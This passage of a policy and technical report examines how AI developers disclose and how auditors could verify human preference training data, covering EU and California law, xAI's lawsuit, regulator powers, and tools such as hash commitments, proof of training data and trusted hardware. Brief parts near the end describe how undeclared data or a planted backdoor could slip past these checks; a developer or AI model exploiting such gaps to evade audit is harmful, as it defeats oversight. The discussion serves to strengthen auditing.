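Contracts may be a bigger obstacle than money, because vendors' standard terms often forbid releasing the data. Lambert explains that vendors have more demand than they can meet and give priority to large or famous customers, so a university group may have to accept those terms. Vendors want to keep leading AI companies as customers, so these companies have a better chance of negotiating a right to publish the records, or at least to show them to an auditor, though they would need to do so before signing.

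### What a rival could gain

Anthropic told the index that it withholds details of its human-generated data "to protect competitive advantages and intellectual property". It gave the same reason for not disclosing how much water it used to train the model. A reason general enough to cover both doesn't show how a competitor could use the names of Anthropic's data vendors. Writer cited the proprietary nature of its models, confidentiality and security for refusing to give outsiders access to its training data, also without details. xAI has challenged a California disclosure law in court on trade-secret grounds.

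The argument is easier to judge separately for guidelines, labels and complete records, because a rival would gain something different from each.

Publishing rater guidelines would save a competitor some work, because they contain decisions about difficult cases that a developer may have reached only after months of disputes with raters. But a competitor can already learn much of the intended style by using the chatbot, and OpenAI's published Model Spec contains many decisions of the same kind. OpenAI also published the InstructGPT guidelines while it was developing the method that made ChatGPT possible. The commercial case for secrecy seems weakest for guidelines, at least for general instructions about tone, honesty and helpfulness. It is stronger for specialised instructions, such as how an expert should grade a difficult piece of code.

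The case for keeping labels secret depends on who the rival is. A leading developer would gain little from another company's old labels because comparisons go out of date quickly. Lambert notes that Meta collected its data for Llama 2 in 14 stages. A newcomer with no budget for raters could gain much more, as the 200 or more models trained on HH-RLHF show. Publishing old comparisons would therefore mostly help researchers, and companies that are not yet serious competitors.

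The prompts and responses in a comparison may be worth more than the label. Prompts determine which subjects a model is trained on, and Lambert says that writing them is now one of the main uses of human labour in post-training. A rival could also train a weaker model to imitate the responses. A developer could reduce this risk by publishing statistics about the choices, such as Movva and colleagues' list of preferred features, instead of the text.

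Complete records would reveal the most, because they would show which vendors, raters and filters produced useful data and which experiments failed. Lambert thinks developers probably waste millions of dollars on preference data that never reaches a final model. A competitor who saw the discarded batches and the reasons for discarding them might avoid the same mistakes.

These are also the records an auditor most needs. Companies have a strong commercial reason not to publish a full log, but it does not justify withholding the log from an auditor who is bound to secrecy and does not work for a competitor.

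IBM gave direct access to its training data to Schellman, an outside firm that audited IBM for certification under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI. A company can therefore let outsiders examine its data without publishing it. However, Schellman may not have examined any human preferences. There may have been few to examine, since IBM reports no new human-generated data and no use of customers' prompts.

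IBM also thinks openness is good for business. In IBM Research's *How IBM Granite became a leader in responsible AI*, Heiko Ludwig, who manages data platforms for the company's Granite models, describes its pitch to customers as "Here is how the sausage is made". Business customers do seem to encourage disclosure. In the index, the four companies that sell mainly to businesses averaged about five times as many points as the other nine for disclosing the data, computing power and other resources behind their models.

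Companies with a large consumer chatbot have less reason to follow IBM's example. Their users rarely ask for training records before signing up, and their preference logs are probably larger and more valuable than any data IBM has shown an auditor. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all ranked in the middle of the index. Wan and colleagues suggest that such companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low score but see little benefit in a high one.

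## What the law requires

The European Union and California now require developers to publish some information about their training data, and regulators in several places can require them to disclose more confidentially. Most of these rules were written to address concerns about copyright and privacy, so they cover human feedback as one item among many. China is the exception, with detailed rules about the people who label data.

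### The EU's public summary

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, requires every provider of a general-purpose model on the EU market to publish a summary of its training content. Providers must use the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The form covers all stages of training, including alignment and fine-tuning, so it covers human feedback.

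The form is fairly demanding about web data. A large company has to list the top 10% of the domains it scraped, measured by the amount of content. It is much less demanding about human feedback:

| Part of the form | Records it covers | What the provider must write |
|---|---|---|
| User data | Data from people's use of the provider's models and other products | Yes or no, a general description of the products, and the type of data, such as text or images |
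| Synthetic data | AI feedback, along with other training on a model's output | The names of any models on the market that produced it, and some information about other models |
| Other sources | Datasets that people labelled for the provider, and human data used in reinforcement learning | A description in ordinary prose |

The form sets no minimum length for that last description. The provider doesn't have to give the number of comparisons, the rater guidelines, the raters' pay or how often the raters agreed. It also doesn't have to say whether the user data included users' ratings. For more detail on personal data, the European Commission's *General FAQ* refers readers to companies' own privacy statements.

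A provider could report comparisons bought from an outside firm under "other sources", as labelling that it commissioned, or under a separate heading for private datasets from third parties. Providers report each dataset only once, under the heading they consider most relevant. Two companies with identical contracts could therefore report the same kind of data under different headings, and a reader comparing their summaries might think only one of them used raters.

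For each type of content, providers report the total size of their data from all sources, after processing, as one of three broad ranges. They don't have to reveal what share came from raters or count data they discarded. The Commission says it designed the form to protect trade secrets, including "the precise manner in which providers curate the data".

The form's purpose explains many of these gaps. The Commission wants the summaries to help copyright holders and people whose personal data a company used, and to show customers whether a company trains on their data. It also hopes they will help researchers evaluate a model's limitations, but a sentence about "other sources" would not help researchers learn why a model flatters its users.

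The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, can check whether a provider has filled in the form correctly and ask for corrections. It will not check whether particular items were in the training data. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers have had to publish for new models since August 2025 and have until August 2027 for older ones. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the AI Office spent the first year helping companies comply and gained its formal powers to investigate and enforce on 2 August 2026.

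The prospect of fines may have encouraged companies to publish. OpenAI, Google and xAI had not published summaries by early March 2026, according to *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, an article in Tech Policy Press. All three have since done so. xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) is dated 8 July, less than four weeks before the AI Office could enforce the rule.

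Compliance is still patchy. The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* lists 80 summaries. It also has a preliminary list of 46 other models whose summaries the researchers could not find but think the law requires. That list includes recent models from IBM and Writer, which scored among the highest in the Foundation Model Transparency Index, so a company that discloses a lot voluntarily may still miss a legal deadline. The lab also reports that the AI Office is investigating whether companies are complying.

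*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes the method the lab uses to grade summaries for transparency and usefulness. GPT-6 Astra's summary received a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, while that of Pleias, a small French developer, received an A+ for both. These grades cover all the training data, so they don't show how well a company described its raters.

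### What European regulators can see

The AI Act also requires documentation that the public never sees. Companies can prepare it with the *Model Documentation Form*, which is part of a voluntary code of practice for complying with the Act. The form requires a description of the "methods and resources used to annotate data". The AI Office can request this description, and national authorities can obtain it through the AI Office. Companies that build products on the model do not receive it.

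The form recommends 300 words for the answer, in which the company also has to explain how it obtained and selected its data, how it generated synthetic data and how it acquired rights to third-party data. An equal split would leave about 75 words for its raters. Some large developers employ thousands of raters on many projects, so in 75 words they could hardly do more than name the vendors and the type of feedback.

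A regulator could learn more from other answers. The company describes its training process in about 400 words, and the form's example mentions post-training "on a dataset of human preferences". It also explains how and why it made its main design choices, in about 200 words. This partly meets Orr's objection that dataset disclosures omit the reasons behind decisions, but only officials receive the explanation, and they must keep trade secrets confidential.

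Article 91 of the Act lets the Commission request any information beyond these documents that it needs to assess whether a provider of a general-purpose model is complying. Under Article 92, the Commission can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, and can request access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including the source code. A provider that refuses or gives misleading information risks a fine of the same size as for a missing summary.

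Article 92 provides for access to the model and does not mention its training data, so a request for preference records would fit better under Article 91. The Commission would have to explain why it needed the records. That should be easy if evidence contradicted a company's claim that it had not trained on user data. It would be harder if officials only suspected that raters had rewarded flattery, because the Act has no general rule against a flattering model. However, providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce large-scale risks, and the Commission could argue that it needed the records to check that work.

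The rules for high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications, go further. Article 10 requires good data practices, expressly including annotation and labelling, and it requires datasets to be sufficiently representative for their purpose. Providers must describe their labelling procedures in the technical documentation. National authorities can get full access to the training, validation and testing datasets when their work requires it.

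These duties were due to start in August 2026. In May, Reuters' *EU countries, lawmakers clinch provisional deal on watered-down AI rules* (2026) reported an agreement to delay parts of the Act, and the resulting amendments moved the start to 2 December 2027. High-risk systems built into regulated products, such as machinery, have until 2 August 2028.

Even then, these powers may not reach the preference logs behind general-purpose chatbots. A firm that builds a recruitment tool on someone else's model probably holds only the data it used to adapt the model. An authority could inspect that data and learn nothing about the millions of comparisons the original developer may have used. It could ask the AI Office for the developer's documentation, but it would get the same 300-word answer.

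### California's AB 2013

California's law on training data, AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to generative AI systems released since the start of 2022 and available to Californians, with exceptions for some security, aviation and military systems. Developers must post a "high-level summary" of their datasets that covers 12 topics. Several of the topics listed in AGORA's *California AB-1170, SEC. 35 (Generative AI Training Data Documentation 2025)* apply to human feedback.

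One requirement, more specific than anything in the EU's public form, is that developers describe "the types of labels used" in any dataset that includes labels. Read strictly, this would require a company to say whether its raters chose between two responses, scored them on a scale or wrote corrections. Developers must also give the number of data points, at least as a range, and disclose whether and why they cleaned or modified the datasets. Removing inconsistent raters would seem to count as cleaning.

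The Californian law also covers more uses of the data than the EU summary, which covers only training. The law's definition of training includes "testing, validating, or fine tuning", according to the National Law Review's *California Enacts Additional Generative AI Bills Touching Training Data*. If OpenAI used Project Lily's ratings only to evaluate its models, it could leave them out of its EU summary but would apparently have to account for them in California.

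The main weakness of AB 2013 is enforcement. Shen and colleagues point out that it puts no agency in charge and has no standard form or procedure for checking statements. California's attorney general would probably have to sue under the state's general unfair competition law, which allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. A penalty of $15 million would require at least 6,000 violations, and it is unclear how a court would count them.

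Private lawsuits are possible but difficult. The person suing must have lost money because the developer failed to make the disclosure, and can win only an order to comply or the return of money. A user whose ratings a company used without mentioning them would struggle to show such a loss. Shen and colleagues add that full disclosure could give copyright holders evidence for much larger claims, so a company might reasonably decide that it would cost less to break this law than to comply.

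### What the companies wrote

OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* is about 250 words long and covers all the company's systems together. Anthropic's Californian statement is longer, and Johnston's *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?* quotes and criticises much of it. Google's most direct statement about human feedback is in its *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card*, which is a general description of the model, not a form that either law prescribes.

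| Statement | People who label or create data | User data |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, California | "Human trainers and researchers" provide or generate information | Users also provide or generate information, and can opt out of training |
| OpenAI, EU summary for GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI and its vendors create data, in some cases with experienced professionals | Interactions with products such as ChatGPT and Codex, subject to users' settings |
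| Anthropic, California | Lists human preference data as a type of data, and labelling services as a source | Contributions from users who opt in |
| Anthropic, EU summary for Claude Opus 5 | Mentions preference data used in reinforcement learning, but not who supplied it | Chats and coding sessions from users who agree or who send feedback; employees' use of internal models |
| xAI, EU summary for Grok 4.5 | Data from contractors; xAI and third parties create data | Interactions with Grok, subject to users' settings |
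| Google, model card for Gemini 3 Pro | Human preference data used in post-training | Data from Google's products and from interactions with the model |

Only Anthropic and Google mention preference data by name. None of the companies discloses the number of comparisons, the instructions to raters or the share of labels that came from AI. OpenAI's California statement doesn't mention labels, although the law requires developers to describe the types of labels they used.

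Companies also interpret the same questions differently. The EU form asks whether the company trained on user interactions with "the AI model". xAI and Anthropic answered yes. OpenAI answered no, but reported under the next question that it had used interactions with ChatGPT and Codex. It may have taken "the AI model" to mean only GPT-6 Astra, which had no public users before its release. A reader who looked only at the first answer would wrongly conclude that OpenAI had not trained on user interactions.

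Anthropic's summary has a similar problem. The form gives human-labelled datasets and human data for reinforcement learning as examples of "other sources", but Anthropic mentions only physical texts there. Yet Anthropic's *How do you use personal data in model training?* lists data that "users or crowd workers provide" as training data. Perhaps the company reported the crowd workers' data as private datasets from third parties, which it describes only as covering "diverse domains and content types".

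Anthropic's summary also states that if a user sends feedback through the thumbs buttons, their chats and coding sessions may become training data. It does not state whether the click itself becomes a label or a reward signal, as OpenAI's thumbs clicks did in the GPT-4o update of April 2025. An auditor would need to know this, because training a model to imitate a chat affects it differently from training it on a rating of that chat.

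xAI and OpenAI describe the data that they and outside firms create in almost the same words, as data to "help our models improve on a wide variety of tasks". That could mean comparisons, model answers, rubrics or programming exercises. OpenAI's example of professionals who created data about office work suggests that at least some of it is not preference data.

A standard form does have advantages. Johnston notes that Anthropic's Californian statement refers to "billions of tokens", which he considers far too low. The EU summary required Anthropic to choose one of three ranges, and it reported more than 10 trillion tokens of text for Opus 5 alone. A similar set of ranges for the number of human comparisons would be easy to fill in and would show whether a company used thousands or millions.

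But companies may answer even a specific question vaguely. The EU form requires a list of scraped domains, yet Anthropic described kinds of sites and mentioned domain endings such as ".com" and ".org", while OpenAI and xAI listed only types of site. If companies can leave out this required list, a new question about raters would achieve little unless the AI Office insisted on an answer.

Vague statements may also spread. Goodwin's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026) suggests that many smaller developers had been waiting to see what the largest ones would post and would probably follow their approach. Johnston thinks that Anthropic's statement is possibly the best of its kind but still fails to meet the law's minimum requirements, partly because it does not say when the company first used its datasets.

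### xAI's lawsuit

xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025, three days before AB 2013 took effect. According to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), the company called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" and argued that information about its datasets is valuable because it is secret. It claims that the law breaches the US Constitution in three ways, by taking its property without compensation, forcing it to speak and being too vague.

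On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continues. MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) quotes him as saying that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits", but a company that wants emergency relief has to show that it will probably win. As Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* emphasises, the judge did not decide that the law was constitutional.

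xAI has appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. In July, MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026) reported Bonta's argument that AB 2013 regulates only commercial speech, because it requires facts that help consumers choose between products. US courts generally let governments regulate commercial speech more freely than political speech. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, supports the law. In Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), it argues that courts should apply a relaxed test to laws that bring out accurate information about commercial products, and that AB 2013 does not seem to place an undue burden on xAI.

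The statements companies have published so far make the trade-secret argument look weak. A competitor could probably do little with xAI's sentence about data that it and third parties create. xAI could reply that California might later demand more detail, and that the law doesn't make clear how much detail a "high-level summary" needs. Both points have some force, since the law's supporters also complain that the published statements are too vague.

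A law forcing companies to publish their preference logs would face much stronger objections, since a court might well treat such detailed records as trade secrets. Confidential inspection by a regulator would be easier to defend, because the information would stay secret and the company would not have to make any public statement.

### The FTC's demand to OpenAI

American regulators can ask about human feedback even without a law specific to AI. In July 2023, the Washington Post published a 20-page demand that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, had sent to OpenAI. The FTC was investigating whether OpenAI had handled personal data unfairly or deceptively, or had harmed consumers, for example by damaging their reputations with false statements. Among many other things, the FTC asked OpenAI to explain its process for reinforcement learning from human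 feedback.

In such an investigation, the FTC can require documents and sworn testimony as well as written answers, so it could in principle ask for the feedback records themselves. If a company refuses, the agency can ask a federal court to order it to comply. FTC demands also routinely instruct companies to stop deleting relevant documents, so an investigation can make a company keep feedback records it would otherwise have discarded, though only while the investigation lasts.

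This power is most useful for testing what a company has already claimed. If a developer advertised that a representative group of people had shaped its chatbot, the FTC could ask for its recruitment records and the votes it threw out, and treat a false claim as deception. The agency has less to test when a company has revealed nothing about its raters. The threat of an investigation might therefore discourage companies from publishing the detailed descriptions that researchers want.

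The demand also applied only to OpenAI, and the answers went to the agency rather than the public. It did not require other developers to document their feedback, nor did it give researchers a way to learn from OpenAI's.

### China's rules on data labelling

China regulates data labelling more directly. Its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in China. Article 8 requires providers to write clear and workable labelling rules, train the people who apply them, assess the quality of the labels and check a sample for accuracy. A rater's choice between two responses would naturally count as a label.

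A national standard on the security of data annotation for generative AI, GB/T 45674-2025, took effect in November 2025. It covers labelling tools and rules, how annotators are trained and assessed, and how their work is checked. The "T" in its number marks it as a recommended standard, so companies generally have no duty to follow it, but authorities can use it as a guide to what the binding rules require.

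A 2024 technical document from China's cybersecurity standards committee gives a good example of such requirements. The provider must train and test annotators itself, and be able to suspend those who no longer meet the standard. The same person may not both label and review within one task. At least one reviewer must approve every label that concerns safety. For labels meant to make the model more capable, people check a sample from each batch, and the provider relabels inaccurate work.

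The document also requires providers to give annotators enough time for each task. Time and training were two of the main complaints in the Communications Workers of America's survey, and neither the EU's public form nor AB 2013 covers either.

However, the Chinese rules aim largely to control content. The 2024 document's list of safety risks includes material that violates "core socialist values", and reviewers check that annotators have applied the official categories. In Coyne's terms, the annotators extend a policy that the state partly sets. High agreement among annotators would show that they had followed the policy but reveal little about what Chinese users prefer.

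Article 19 of the interim measures requires a provider under inspection to explain the source, size and type of its training data and its labelling rules, and to supply necessary technical and data support. That wording seems broad enough to cover human feedback records. The provider gives this material to the government, and the measures do not make it available to independent researchers or the public.

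### Keeping and opening the log

None of the binding rules described here expressly requires a developer to keep or publish its full preference log, including discarded records, though some require companies to keep documents about the data. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice promise to keep old versions of their model documentation for ten years after release, and providers of high-risk systems will have to keep their technical documentation for the same period. A company could meet either obligation after deleting every comparison, and European privacy law may give it a reason to delete records that identify people once it no longer needs them.

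Regulators have more power to inspect the records that still exist. The EU's rules for high-risk systems give the clearest right of access to datasets, but they do not yet apply. The Commission, the FTC and the Chinese authorities could probably obtain some records through their general powers, if they could justify the request.

| Regime | What it requires about human feedback | Who receives it | How officials can check | Penalty |
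|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU public summary | A general description of user data, AI feedback and human-labelled data | The public | The AI Office reviews the form and can request more information | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU documentation for general-purpose models | On the code's form, the methods and resources used to annotate data | The AI Office and, through it, national authorities, on request | Requests for information and evaluations of the model | The same |
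| EU rules for high-risk systems, from December 2027 | Good labelling practices and a description of the procedures | National authorities | Access to training, validation and testing datasets where necessary | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, usually whichever is higher |
| California's AB 2013 | Types of labels, sources, number of data points and any cleaning | The public | No set procedure; the attorney general can sue | Up to $2,500 per violation |
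| FTC demand to OpenAI, 2023 | An explanation of its RLHF process | The FTC | Demands for documents and sworn testimony | A court order, with penalties for defying it |
| China's interim measures | Labelling rules, training for annotators and checks on their work | The authorities, during inspections | Inspections, with technical and data support from the provider | Warnings, orders to correct faults and suspension of the service; other laws may add fines |

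## Getting access to the records and proving them complete

Even where the law lets officials inspect records, an auditor must first be given access to them and confirm that they are the ones the developer used. Social media researchers have run into both problems, and their experience suggests what would happen with human feedback.

### Four ways in

| Way in | What the auditor can do | Main weakness |
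|---|---|---|
| Public release | Use any method and any tools, as can everyone else | It exposes users and raters, and nobody can take the data back |
| Vetted-researcher scheme | Use the data that an authority approves for one project | It is slow, and researchers must know what to ask for |
| Secure room or server | Read and analyse the records without copying them | The auditor depends on the equipment the host provides |
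| Remote queries | Send in a question or program and receive the result | The auditor can't notice anything outside the question |

A regulator could combine these, for example by letting vetted researchers work on a secure server. To look for mislabelled comparisons as Min and colleagues did, auditors would have to train a reward model on that server as well as read the records. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends giving auditors tools, computing power, and internal documents such as meeting notes and decision logs. It also warns that deeper access increases the risk of leaks and theft.

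Remote queries expose the least text, but they can still reveal a person's choices. Suppose an auditor asks how many of 200 raters chose the warm response for the panicking presenter, and the answer is 138. If the auditor then asks about everyone except one rater and gets 137, that rater must have chosen the warm response. To guard against this, a system can add noise or refuse such pairs of questions. Neither safeguard makes up for the auditor's inability to browse the records. Movva and colleagues had to read examples before they understood why raters seemed to dislike sustainability.

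### Trials with social media data

The European Union has the most ambitious system of vetted access. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, its online safety law, lets approved researchers request unpublished data from platforms and search engines with more than 45 million users in the EU. Researchers apply to a national authority, which assesses them and acts as an intermediary with the company, according to Coimisiún na Meán's *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025). Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish media regulator, handles many of the cases because most of the large platforms have their European base in Ireland.

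Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026), in *If at first you don’t succeed*, describe what happened when their team applied for TikTok data on 28 October 2025, the day the application portal opened. The team wanted to study paid political content on the platform around Romania's 2024 presidential election, and its request included reported posts and TikTok's internal enforcement guidelines, which are roughly equivalent to rater guidelines.

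The Irish regulator refused the application in February 2026 because it failed five of seven requirements. The team had not, for example, justified the data and periods it asked for or shown that it could keep the data secure. There was also a clerical failure, since the proof that the researchers worked at universities was not in an official language of the Irish authority. Goanta and Iamnitchi accept much of the blame and think that such sensitive data needs strict safeguards. They advise universities to treat an application as a legal procedure and involve lawyers and security staff from the start.

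By 19 May 2026, national authorities had received 49 applications and were still assessing them, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Researchers can already request public data directly from the platforms. The blog Snurblog reports that X rejected about three quarters of these requests, while TikTok approved about three quarters. The Commission has fined X, and Tech Policy Press' *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* attributes €40 million of the fine to breaches of X's duty to share public data.

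This scheme could become a way to study human feedback. Bruns (2026), in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, notes that the Commission has designated ChatGPT as a search engine under the Act. Researchers might therefore be able to request its feedback records if they could show they needed them to study a systemic risk, such as harm to minors. They would also have to specify which records they need, and *Puppets or partners* (2026) warns that researchers without earlier access may not know enough to do so. For example, if OpenAI records its reasons for excluding ratings, a researcher who didn't know this would be unlikely to request those reasons.

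An earlier case shows that researchers can get access to data and still need an outside source to discover that it is incomplete. In February 2020, Facebook gave academics in a programme called Social Science One a dataset on the web links its users saw and shared. Facebook had accidentally left out American users with no detectable political leanings, about half of its users in the country. Dozens of papers relied on the data before Facebook admitted the error in September 2021, according to a news report relayed in Slashdot's *Facebook Admits It Sent Misinformation Researchers Flawed Data*. Tech Newsday's *Facebook Provides Researchers Probing Site Incomplete Data* (2021) credits the discovery to Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino, who noticed that the data didn't match a report Facebook had published about its most widely viewed content.

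### How inspectors check clinical trials

Drug regulators have inspected confidential records for decades. In a clinical trial, a drug company typically pays hospitals to test its product, and the hospitals keep the original medical notes. Inspectors can visit a hospital, choose some participants and compare the results the company submitted with those notes. The consent form tells participants that inspectors may see their records.

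Much of the procedure for clinical trial records would suit human feedback. The hospital keeps the list that links participants' codes to their names, and a labelling contractor could do the same for raters. Anyone who corrects an entry must leave the original readable and record who changed it and when. The hospital also logs everyone it screens and enrols, so the company can't easily drop participants with unfavourable results. Staff also check that the amount of the drug delivered matches the total given out, returned or destroyed. EU law requires the company and the doctors in charge to keep the trial's main file for at least 25 years after the trial ends.

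Drug companies put up with all this because they can't sell a new drug without approval. AI developers can release a chatbot without anyone approving their preference data, so they have much less reason to cooperate.

### Fixing the records with hashes

A developer's staff could rewrite a digital record without leaving a visible trace. A cryptographic hash function makes such changes detectable by turning a file of any size into a short code, called a hash, usually 256 bits long. The same file always produces the same hash, but changing even one letter produces a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash under a modern function.

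A developer could use hashes to commit itself to a preference log in four steps:

1. When a rater submits a judgement, the developer's system adds a long random number to the record and hashes the result.
2. At the end of the day, the system joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair. It repeats this with the new hashes until only one is left, called the root.
3. The developer publishes the root and the number of records in a place where it can't change them later, such as a regulator's register.
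4. Months later, an auditor picks a record at random. The developer produces it, along with the few other hashes needed to recalculate the root.

With four records, whose hashes are h₁ to h₄, the calculation is

root = H(H(h₁, h₂), H(h₃, h₄)),

where H is the hash function. To show that record 3 belongs to the log, the developer hands over that record, its random number, h₄ and the combined hash of the first pair. The auditor calculates h₃, combines it with h₄, and then combines the result with the hash of the first pair. If someone had changed the rater's choice from "warm" to "blunt" after publication, the answer would not match the root. For a log of 170,000 records, the developer would need to supply at most 18 hashes, which take up less than 600 bytes.

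The random number protects the rater. A simple comparison has only two possible choices, so without the random number, someone who knew everything else in the record could hash both versions and see which one matched.

A match proves that the record existed in this form when the developer published the root, and that nobody has changed it since. The developer could still have edited it before then, so daily publication is better than yearly. The match doesn't prove that a person made the judgement, that the log is complete or that the developer trained a model on it.

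Hashes also allow some deletion. If a user asks the developer to erase a conversation, the developer can delete the record and its random number but keep the hash. An auditor could then see that the record had existed but could not read it. The developer would need to log the reason for each deletion, or it could use privacy as an excuse for removing awkward records.

### Looking for missing records

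Shen and colleagues distinguish between checking that a developer used the data it disclosed and checking that it disclosed all the data it used. They consider the second very difficult for an outsider who doesn't know which missing data to test for.

For human feedback, an auditor may have an independent list of judgements, because contractors keep records of the work they bill for. The auditor could pick judgements from the contractor's records and ask the developer to show that each one is in the log. If 1% of the judgements were missing from the log, a random sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. To look for invented judgements, the auditor could also pick records from the log and ask the contractor to identify who made each one.

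This check would be stronger if the rating software sent the contractor a copy of each hash as a receipt when the rater submits a judgement. The contractor couldn't read the records from the hashes, but its copies would reveal if the developer later dropped a judgement. The two companies could still collude, and a contractor that depends on one large customer might feel pressure to do so.

Users aren't paid for clicking a thumbs-up button, so an auditor can't check their feedback against payroll records. An auditor could instead open ordinary accounts, rate some responses and later ask for proof that those ratings are in the log. This would reveal a general failure to record clicks, but probably not the removal of a particular kind of conversation from the log.

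### Linking the records to a model

A developer could keep a perfect log and train its model on something else. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) introduced the "proof of training data" to address this. The developer gives a trusted examiner the data, the training code and a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. The examiner then applies three kinds of test.

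One test makes it hard to invent a suitable dataset afterwards. Before training, the developer calculates a number s from all n records:

s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₙ) ∘ r).

Here d₁ to dₙ are the records, ∘ means joining the codes end to end, and r is a random number the developer chooses. The value of s determines the model's starting weights and the order in which it sees the data. If the developer later changed even one record, the order given by s would be entirely different and wouldn't match the checkpoints.

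Another test relies on memorisation. A model temporarily fits the examples it has just seen unusually well. For a record d and a checkpoint W, Choi and colleagues measure this as

M(d, W) = average loss on unseen examples − loss on d.

The value should jump at the first checkpoint after the model trained on d. If it doesn't jump for a batch of records, the developer probably didn't train on them.

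Finally, the examiner can retrain the model from one checkpoint to the next and check whether the result nearly matches the recorded checkpoint. This takes a lot of computation, so the examiner does it only for suspicious or randomly chosen stretches of training. It is the only one of these tests that directly exposes data the developer added without declaring it.

The tests of order and memorisation use about 1.3% as much computing power as the original training when applied to 1% of the data. Choi and colleagues ran their main experiments on a model with 124 million parameters and checked the memorisation effect on published models with up to one billion. They acknowledge that the method would miss a modest amount of extra data in a few stretches of training, so it could not find a planted backdoor. The examiner also needs hardware that can repeat parts of the training run.

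The method doesn't cover reinforcement learning, where the model generates the training data during training. But developers train reward models, and commonly DPO models, on a fixed set of comparisons, so an adapted version might work for both. The developer would also have to commit to the language model it started from, since neither kind of training begins with random weights. The method could handle weekly deliveries from a contractor, because Choi and colleagues describe a variant that calculates a new s for each large batch.

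A newer method catches added data more reliably. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) uses a program that runs alongside training and signs a record of every step, including a hash of the data and a fingerprint of the model before and after. The program also repeats about 1% of the steps, chosen at random, to check that the declared data produces the recorded change. On models with up to two billion parameters, split across several processors, this made training at most 19% slower. The practical version assumes that a dishonest developer can't tamper with the signing program, although it runs on the developer's own machines.

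Checking 1% of the steps works well for pretraining, which has many steps, but preference training is much shorter. With 64 comparisons per step, a dataset of 170,000 takes about 2,700 steps. A developer could fit 850 undeclared comparisons into 14 steps, and a 1% check would have only about a 13% chance of repeating any of those steps. But a run this short takes little compute to repeat in full.

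### Audits inside secure hardware

Some processors can run a program in a protected area called a trusted execution environment. The hardware encrypts the memory there so the machine's owner can't read or alter it. It also signs a statement identifying the software it loaded, and an outsider can check the signature against the manufacturer's key.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses a protected area of hardware to let an auditor test a model without either side revealing its secrets. The developer sends in the encrypted model, and the auditor sends in encrypted test questions and code. The hardware runs the test and publishes a signed result, with hashes that identify the model and the test. The prototype used a compressed version of the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80, compared with $0.12 for the uncompressed model on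 an ordinary graphics processor, mostly because the protected area had no graphics processor. The researchers think suitable hardware could reduce the cost to about five times the normal price.

Their prototype tests a model's behaviour, but the same arrangement could hold a preference log in place of the model. For instance, the auditor would send in a program that measured inter-rater agreement, and everyone could verify that the published figure was computed from the log with a particular hash.

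*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) goes further and produces signed evidence that a developer fine-tuned a model on a particular dataset. It does the same for data preparation. A developer could create a chain of evidence from the full log, through the filtering program, to the preference dataset and then the reward model. An auditor could then see how many records the filter removed, even if the developer kept their contents secret.

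The method adds less than 11% to the time for common operations. It adds more if the data doesn't fit in protected memory, because the system then has to hash each record every time it reads it. Calculating statistics for a large collection of books took 577 minutes this way, compared with 332 without the hashing. With the whole collection in memory, the hashing added only seconds. Most preference datasets are small enough to fit easily in protected memory.

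In *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the company trains on ordinary processors and saves hashes of intermediate results. The customer later picks some portions of the training to repeat inside secure hardware, so the whole run doesn't have to happen there. If the company tampered with 10% of the portions in a run of 1,000, checking 10 portions would catch it about 65% of the time. For a model with 14 billion parameters, the saved results took up at least 179 gigabytes per 2,048 training examples, which would come to about 15 terabytes for 170,000 examples.

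All these systems require trust in the hardware makers. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) notes that Nvidia did not claim its version was secure against sophisticated physical tampering, and Chantasantitam and colleagues exclude such attacks from their analysis. This is a serious gap when the company being audited owns the building where the machines are kept. Renting machines from an independent cloud company would help, though several of the largest cloud companies build AI models themselves or invest in developers.

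Zero-knowledge proofs let someone prove a mathematical statement without revealing the data behind it. They could remove the need to trust hardware, but they are still far too slow for training large models. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, cite an earlier system that took about 15 minutes to prove each training step of a simple image-recognition network. Their own method proves only how a finished model performs on an auditor's test, and nothing about its training data. Liao, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *VRMaaS*, prove that a score came from a particular reward model. If developers let researchers query their reward models, this would prevent a company from secretly answering with a different one.

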